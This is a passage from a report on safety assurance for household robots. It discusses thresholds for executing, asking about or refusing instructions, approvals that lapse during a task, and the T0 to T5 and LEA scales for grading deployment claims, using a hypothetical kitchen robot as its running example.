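Executing has the lowest expected penalty when p, the probability that the instruction is safe, is above 18/19, or about 95%. Refusing has the lowest when p is below 40%, and in between the robot should ask. The maker can defend these thresholds in a safety case because they follow from stated penalties, but it also has to defend the penalties themselves. A penalty of 20 for an unsafe execution treats it as being as bad as five needless refusals, which is far too low for an instruction that could poison someone. Raising the penalty to 100 moves the execution threshold to about 99%, and the check must then estimate p accurately enough to distinguish 95% from 99%.

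Derner's gate approved none of 142 unsafe test instructions, but the test covered only decisions about text, and no robot moved. The gate was fitted on household instructions, and on new household instructions it had significantly lower costs than the alternatives in all 18 comparisons. When Derner applied it unchanged to a factory cell and a mobile robot, its costs were significantly lower in nine of 18 comparisons and never significantly higher. This is encouraging for an open task set, but a gate tuned on one kind of request clearly loses some of its advantage on another.

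### When an approval lapses

Even a correct approval may become wrong before the robot finishes the task. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, a position paper from October 2026, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues name two properties a robot has to maintain while it works. Protection validity means the constraints the robot is enforcing still express the safety requirement that applies, given the current context and history. Protection viability means the robot still has a justified way to satisfy those constraints.

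Tsai and colleagues use three thought experiments to illustrate how a robot can lose these properties. The paper reports no new experiments.

In one example, a user asks a robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of a table. If the robot's rule is to keep its arm away from the pitcher, it can obey the rule and still drag the pitcher to the floor. The constraint is invalid because the robot has misread the context. SafeGate could make the same mistake, since its plan checker tracks where objects are and whether they are hot or sharp, but not whether one is tangled in another. If the robot can't see where the cord runs, Tsai and colleagues want it to look from another angle or ask before moving the lamp.

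Another case depends on what happened earlier. A robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing the cloth. Later, someone asks it to wipe a pale chair. The folded cloth looks clean, and a task log might record it as cleaned. Tsai and colleagues argue that the restriction on using the cloth should remain until the robot has evidence that this particular cloth is clean. The contract SafeGate compiles for wiping the chair would include that restriction only if the scene description mentioned the paint.

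The remaining case is about viability. A robot is carrying a container when a person steps into its path. Its usual stop works if the container is empty, but throws water at the person if the container is full of water. A gentler stop would avoid both the collision and the spill, but only if the robot starts braking earlier. An ordinary monitor may react too late for the robot to recover.

Tsai and colleagues cite physical tests that make the stopping problem credible. A robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds when its controller didn't account for the liquid, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid's motion, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. The arm stood on a fixed base, so the result doesn't show how a wheeled robot would behave.

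Tsai and colleagues also propose ways to test their hypothetical cases. For the lamp, testers would keep every object in place and change only the cord's route. For the cloth, they would present the same final scene after a verified cleaning, an interrupted one and one that was logged but never happened, then measure how much paint reaches a piece of white fabric. A robot that behaves the same way in every version of a test is ignoring the cord's route or the cloth's cleaning history. Tests like these would suit the kitchen robot's safety case because they check the conditions an approval depends on, which can't be seen from a single miss rate.

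LEASH addresses part of the problem by limiting each approval to the current task, action or monitored operation. Before the gripper opens or pours, the robot pauses and a gate examines new camera images, so it could detect a toddler who arrived after the robot picked up the tea. In simulation, LEASH added less than 2% to the average running time when the planner was GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model. However, during a longer movement, LEASH checks again only before the gripper opens or pours, so the lamp's cord tightening while the arm was moving would not trigger another check.

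More frequent checks also can't restore an option the robot has already lost. If a gate withdraws permission while the robot is holding a full mug, the robot still has to reach a safe end state, so approval should expire while the robot can still reach one.

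## The T0 to T5 proposal for grading deployment claims

An instruction check decides on one request at a time. Someone must also decide which tasks there is enough evidence to let the robot attempt, and how closely a person must watch it. In July 2026, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) proposed a scale for these decisions. Its six levels, T0 to T5, grade how strongly a claim about a robot is justified. The goal is "sustained safe success", meaning the robot reliably completes its intended tasks while the risk stays within acceptable bounds.

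### What a level applies to

A level applies to a specific combination of system version, task, body, environment, authority and evidence, not to a product as a whole. Authority covers what the robot may do on its own and who may command or override it. The kitchen robot could hold T3 for clearing the table, T1 for wiping the worktop and T0 for fetching medicine at the same time.

This avoids the ranking problem raised in the first section, because the scale ranks the support for each claim and not the tasks themselves.

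Yang, Chen and colleagues start from the operational design domain (ODD) used for cars. They consider a label such as "indoor operation" too broad for a robot, so they add attributes that describe the physical work. The entries below are illustrative.

| Attribute | Clearing the table | Warming soup |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | None | Pan, ladle and hob |
| Payload | Up to 1 kg, solid | Up to 2 kg, hot liquid |
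| Object classes | The family's plates, bowls, empty cups and blunt cutlery | Two known pans and the soup bowls |
| Contact modes | Grasping and setting down | Also stirring and pouring |
| Human proximity | Nobody within half a metre of the arm | No child in the kitchen |
| Supervision | An adult in the home | An adult in the kitchen |

Unlike the entries in Negri's ODD table, every row here differs between the two tasks. The boundary must also specify the robot's configuration, workspace, communications and task types. But an engineer can fill in these rows only after someone names the task.

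### From T0 to T5

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | What the claim covers | The human's part |
|---|---|---|
| T0, none | Nothing yet, however impressive the demonstrations | Often undisclosed |
| T1, constrained | Narrow, largely predefined behaviour within independent limits on position, speed, force, energy and workspace | Supervises continuously and handles anything abnormal |
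| T2, partial | Selected or combined skills, with monitoring and a controlled stop after a recognised fault | Stands ready to step in |
| T3, conditional | A complete task under validated conditions, including checking the result and recovering from specified problems | Helps when the robot asks |
| T4, high | Several tasks or combinations of skills in a validated domain, including a defined set of foreseeable failures | Need not respond at once to those failures |
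| T5, sustained | A claim that stays justified while tasks, models and conditions change | Runs the process that reviews each change |

A robot can be quite capable and still be at T0. Figure, a Californian humanoid maker, reported in September that its robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A model trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed 9%. The gain in capability is large, but a completion rate doesn't measure how often the robots broke something or endangered someone, so it could not by itself lift any of those chores above T0.

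At T4, the robot's local protection must keep working even if the robot loses a planner, a learned model or a network connection. If the planner crashed while the kitchen robot was carrying a pan, the robot would still have to put the pan down safely.

A T5 claim still has a boundary. It differs from a T4 claim in that a controlled process keeps checking whether the evidence still justifies the robot's permissions, and restricts or withdraws them when it doesn't. T5 is easy to misread as complete independence because other scales end there. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one, adapted from the levels of driving automation, whose top level is an AI system that performs all tasks without oversight or control.

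### The weakest dimension sets the level

An assessor considers five dimensions. Suppose the maker wants T3 for clearing the table, and an assessor finds the following.

| Dimension | What it covers | Level supported |
|---|---|---|
| Capability adequacy | Success, quality, efficiency, robustness and generalisation | T4 |
| Safety and residual risk | Unsafe successes, severity of violations, exposure and foreseeable harm | T3 |
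| System assurance | Sensing, computing, control, hardware protection and fallback | T3 |
| Evidence sufficiency | Formal, statistical, experimental and field evidence for this exact claim | T3 |
| Deployment governance | Authority, monitoring, incident response and control of changes | T1 |

The claim's level can't exceed that of its least supported safety-critical dimension, so the claim gets T1. Averaging the dimensions would give 2.8 and hide a gap such as having nobody at the company who investigates incidents.

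Yang, Chen and colleagues don't state which dimensions count as safety-critical. They call all five jointly necessary and say strict safeguards can't make up for a robot that fails to provide its service, so capability probably counts. A robot that harmlessly gave up on half its clearings would then miss T3. That result seems right for a buyer, though it might not matter to a safety regulator.

The rule also discards information, since one T1 claim may need a better gripper while another needs only an incident team. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, argues that no single autonomy level captures what physical deployment requires. It asks developers to report several things separately, including who chooses the goal, who turns it into actions and which constraints are enforced outside the model. A maker could address much of this objection by publishing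 all five grades beside the overall level.

An assessor may downgrade a claim when its evidence expires, monitoring becomes unavailable, an incident remains unresolved, or the configuration or operating domain changes. The proposal doesn't specify who makes that decision or how quickly. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for grading coding agents, makes demotion automatic when a regression test or production data push a metric past its threshold. Under a similar rule, the kitchen robot's T3 claim could lapse as soon as the software that detects people went offline, and the robot would put down its plate and wait for an adult.

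### Three claims for the kitchen robot

The next table gives an example claim for each of T1, T2 and T3. The tasks and conditions are invented, but they follow the definitions.

| | T1: wiping the worktop | T2: loading the dishwasher | T3: clearing the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Wipes a cold, bare worktop along a preset path | Picks up, carries and racks rinsed plates and cups that an adult has set out | Finds the dishes, moves them to the worktop, checks the table and retries a missed grasp |
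| Who must be watching | An adult beside the robot throughout, within reach of the stop button | An adult in the kitchen who can step in promptly | Nobody continuously, but an adult at home answers when the robot asks |
| Evidence needed | Tests of the independent limits and the stop button, and repeated wiping runs | Safe-success rates for each skill, fault tests, and trials of how well adults intervene | Complete clearings with planned problems, tests of how early the robot asks for help, and a safety argument like the one built with York's method |

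For the T1 claim, testers should try to make the robot exceed its limits. They could command the arm to push too hard or leave the worktop, and check that the limits hold whatever the learned policy does. Smooth wiping runs would not show that the limits hold, because the policy might never have approached one.

The T2 claim depends on the adult as well as the robot. An adult in the kitchen, like a remote operator, may react too slowly to stop a moving arm, so Yang, Chen and colleagues would have automatic protection handle fast physical hazards. They think people are better suited to resolving ambiguous situations, giving authorisation and choosing how to recover. They also want takeovers tested under realistic workloads.

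The adult may also stop paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) addresses the same problem for software agents at financial institutions. It gives a deployment credit for human approval only if the log shows that people consider the requests. If they accept everything by reflex, an assessor classifies the deployment as having no human approval. By the same reasoning, a parent who taps "yes" half a second after every prompt does not count as a fallback, and the dishwasher claim should lose its T2 grade.

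T3 needs evidence about whole tasks because small risks accumulate. Suppose clearing a table takes 100 separate actions, each with a 0.1% chance of an unsafe result. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe result per clearing is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

A family that clears the table 1,000 times a year would see this about 95 times. Most of these failures might be trivial, such as a nudged glass, but testing each skill separately would have made the robot look almost flawless. The actions also may not be independent, since grease from one plate can make the next one slip.

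### Replacing the gripper

Suppose the maker now fits a gripper that is 300 grams lighter, with narrower fingers that are 4 centimetres longer. Yang, Chen and colleagues treat tools and grippers as part of the robot's body because changing them alters its inertia, reach, sensing coverage, braking distance and contact pressure. Evidence gathered with one gripper therefore doesn't establish a claim about another.

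Read strictly, this puts all three claims at T0 as soon as the maker swaps the gripper, because none of them described the robot with its new gripper. The maker then analyses the impact of the change to decide which evidence still applies. Minor changes may need only targeted tests, while a change to the body may require a new evaluation of the whole system.

| Claim | What the new gripper undermines | How the maker could restore it |
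|---|---|---|
| T1: wiping | The position limit applies to the wrist, so the fingertips can now reach 4 cm past the edge of the worktop | Reset the limits, test them again and repeat the wiping runs |
| T2: dishwasher | Nobody has tested grasping, racking or slip detection with these fingers | Retest every skill that uses the gripper, and spot-check the driving |
| T3: clearing | The recoveries are untested, and the longer fingers may hide a cup from the camera | Repeat complete clearings with planned problems |

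The claims would be restored in stages. Wiping could resume after perhaps a day of tests. Once the gripping skills passed their tests, the robot could clear the table at T2, with an adult in the kitchen, while the maker collected new evidence for T3.

The wrist monitor described earlier keeps the gripper shut while it holds more than 100 grams, and its zero point allows for the weight of the old gripper. With the new, lighter gripper, a 350-gram bowl registers as 50 grams, so the monitor would let the robot drop it in mid-air. The monitor's code hasn't changed, and it would still pass its software tests.

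A T5 claim would require a process that catches this. The robot would have to recognise the new gripper, and the maker would need a record linking each claim to its assumptions, including the monitor's zero point. The process would also have to work out which assumptions and evidence the tool change invalidates, and regenerate that evidence efficiently. Yang, Chen and colleagues, who proposed T5, list this last step as an open research problem.

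### What other scales grade

The proposal compares its levels with the SAE levels of driving automation and with a scale from AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, but states that the levels aren't equivalent. In September, the chip designer Arm published another scale, with levels RL0 to RL5. More than 80 companies have joined Arm's initiative, according to Spider's Web's *Roboty dostały skalę od 0 do 5* (2026).

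| Scale | What receives the grade | What a higher grade means |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL A to D | A safety requirement | Engineers must meet it more rigorously |
| SAE 0 to 5 | A driving automation system | The system does more of the driving and takes over more of the fallback |
| AgiBot G1 to G5 | A robot's capability | The robot progresses from basic automation, through reusable and learned skills, to a general end-to-end model |
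| Arm RL0 to RL5 | A robot's behaviour | The robot progresses from fixed reactions, through planning and adapting, to improving its own strategies |
| T0 to T5 | A bounded deployment claim | Stronger evidence and governance justify a stronger claim |

The kitchen robot could score very differently on these scales. It might rank at G5 if a single end-to-end model controlled it. The requirement to keep its gripper shut near a toddler would be ASIL D, which sets how much work the engineers must do, not how much they have done. The claim that it can carry boiling water would still be T0 if nobody had tested it. A maker could truthfully advertise the top AgiBot grade for a robot with no substantiated safety claim, and a buyer who knew only that the robot was "level 5" could easily misunderstand.

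### A rival scale with numbers

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, present a closer rival called Levels of Earned Autonomy (LEA). The preprint, which their company Wybe Labs published in September, doesn't cite the T0 to T5 proposal. LEA grades a "grant", which allows one robot to do one class of task at one site. Like the T0 to T5 proposal, it doesn't grade robots as such.

Each grant has an autonomy level from A0 (remote control) to A5 (open autonomy). Eide and Holt provide no way to qualify for A5, because they don't think the available evidence can support it. The grant also records how close the robot's contact with people is, whether the site is industrial, institutional or a home, and how the robot learns. Some of these cap the autonomy level. For example, a robot that physically assists people can't exceed A2 and needs live supervision, however good its record.

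Unlike the T levels, LEA includes numerical thresholds. For a robot that delivers meals in a care home, Eide and Holt suggest at least 400 supervised hours, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, correct use of the fallback procedure in 98% of cases, and no unresolved injury or near miss. A minor injury or near miss suspends the grant automatically, and an injury that needs treatment revokes it.

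The thresholds are easy to apply, but meeting them is weak evidence of a robot's true intervention rate. The limit allows one intervention in 400 hours. If interventions occur at random, a robot that needs them at twice the permitted rate still has a 41% chance of passing, and one at four times the rate has a 9% chance. Eide and Holt describe the thresholds as proposals without empirical validation and are inviting comments until 30 November 2026.

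Homes would need their own thresholds, since LEA doesn't accept evidence from institutions for use in private households. Collecting evidence in each home would also be slow. If a family's 1,000 clearings a year took ten minutes each, the robot would need 2.4 years to accumulate 400 hours. The maker would have to combine evidence from many homes, which may not be similar enough for that.

LEA's contact classes also don't account for what the robot is carrying. Carrying boiling water past a toddler involves no closer contact than handing an adult a towel, though it is more dangerous. The extended ODD covers this better because it lists payloads and object classes.

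The two proposals also differ on learning. LEA allows tested, versioned updates up to A4, but caps a robot that learns on site at A3. The T scale has no such cap and reserves its top level for claims that remain valid after controlled change. For a robot that learned new chores in a family's home, LEA's cap seems more appropriate until somebody shows that a T5 process works.

### Weaknesses of the T scale

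Yang, Chen and colleagues state that their hierarchy is not a certification scheme. They leave thresholds, required scenarios, safeguards and conditions for a downgrade to future profiles for each domain. A profile for household robots would have to specify, for example, how many clean clearings T3 requires and how severe a violation may be. Without a profile, two assessors could read the same file and disagree by a level or more. Giving ten assessors the same evidence and comparing their grades would be a simple test of this.

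The profile would also have to specify which level each task needs, because the scale doesn't. T2 may be enough for loading plates but not for carrying boiling water. A request like "Make me some lunch" also remains difficult, because the robot has to find a supported claim for every step.

A more basic problem is that the levels combine the scope of a claim with the strength of its support. Yang, Chen and colleagues say they are grading justification and not autonomy, yet each step from T1 to T4 widens the task and reduces the human's part. Suppose the kitchen robot wiped worktops along a preset path for ten years without hurting anyone. This narrow, predefined behaviour matches T1, but the proposal also states that a narrowly capable industrial system could support a T4 claim in a tightly constrained, thoroughly validated domain. An assessor wouldn't know which level to assign. Separate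 grades for scope and support would be clearer.

The levels may also confuse the family. In the example above, an adult must stand beside the robot while it wipes a worktop but can leave the room while it clears the table, although wiping seems the safer job. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026), a position paper from October, argues that a trustworthy robot needs bounded physical risk, behaviour that people can anticipate, and users whose expectations match what it has demonstrated. None of the T scale's five dimensions explicitly covers users' expectations. A household profile could require the maker to test whether families remember when they have to watch the robot.

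The paper also warrants some caution. It is a preprint from the company Xspark AI and several universities, including Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong. Xspark promotes its own work as "trustworthy physical intelligence", so it has an interest in how the industry defines the term. The paper describes itself as a synthesis of supplied literature and project materials, not a complete systematic review. It illustrates the levels but does not grade an actual product.

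### Does the scale solve the open-task problem?

Every T level requires a stated boundary, and even T5 doesn't imply competence at arbitrary tasks. The claim "The kitchen robot does what the household asks" states no boundary, so it can't be graded above T0. A maker could claim a level for the mix of requests it recorded in trial homes, but that claim would lapse as families began asking for other things.

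The best argument that the proposal avoids the problem of an open task set is that it brings back the task list. Each supported claim is an entry on that list, and the robot either refuses a task with no entry or does it under close constraints. This is close to the fixed list of chores considered in the first section. The T0 to T5 scale makes the list more informative, but somebody still has to name each task and gather evidence for it.

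The best argument that the T0 to T5 scale can handle an open task set is that nobody can have evidence about a task nobody has thought of, so such a task should be graded T0. The maker then needs a safe way to add tasks, watch them more closely at first and withdraw them when something goes wrong. The T levels provide the steps for this, and T5 describes a process that could keep the task list accurate as it grows. On this view, the robot is general because its list can keep growing, even though it isn't allowed to attempt every task on the first day.

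Which argument is stronger depends partly on how varied people's requests are. Suppose households ask for 1,000 kinds of task, and the second most common comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Claims for the 100 most common tasks would cover 69% of requests. Claims for the top 300 would cover 84%, so a family that made 20 requests a day would still ask for something unsupported about three times a day. If 100 tasks covered 99% of requests instead, the family would make an unsupported request about once every five days, and few owners would notice that the robot supported only certain tasks.

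The proposal offers no way to support a claim about tasks that nobody has specified, so it does not address the problem this report poses. That choice is defensible while the evidence for unfamiliar tasks is so weak. A maker that adopts the scale should publish the share of real requests that fall outside its supported claims, because a buyer can't tell from a T3 badge for clearing the table how often the robot will have to refuse.
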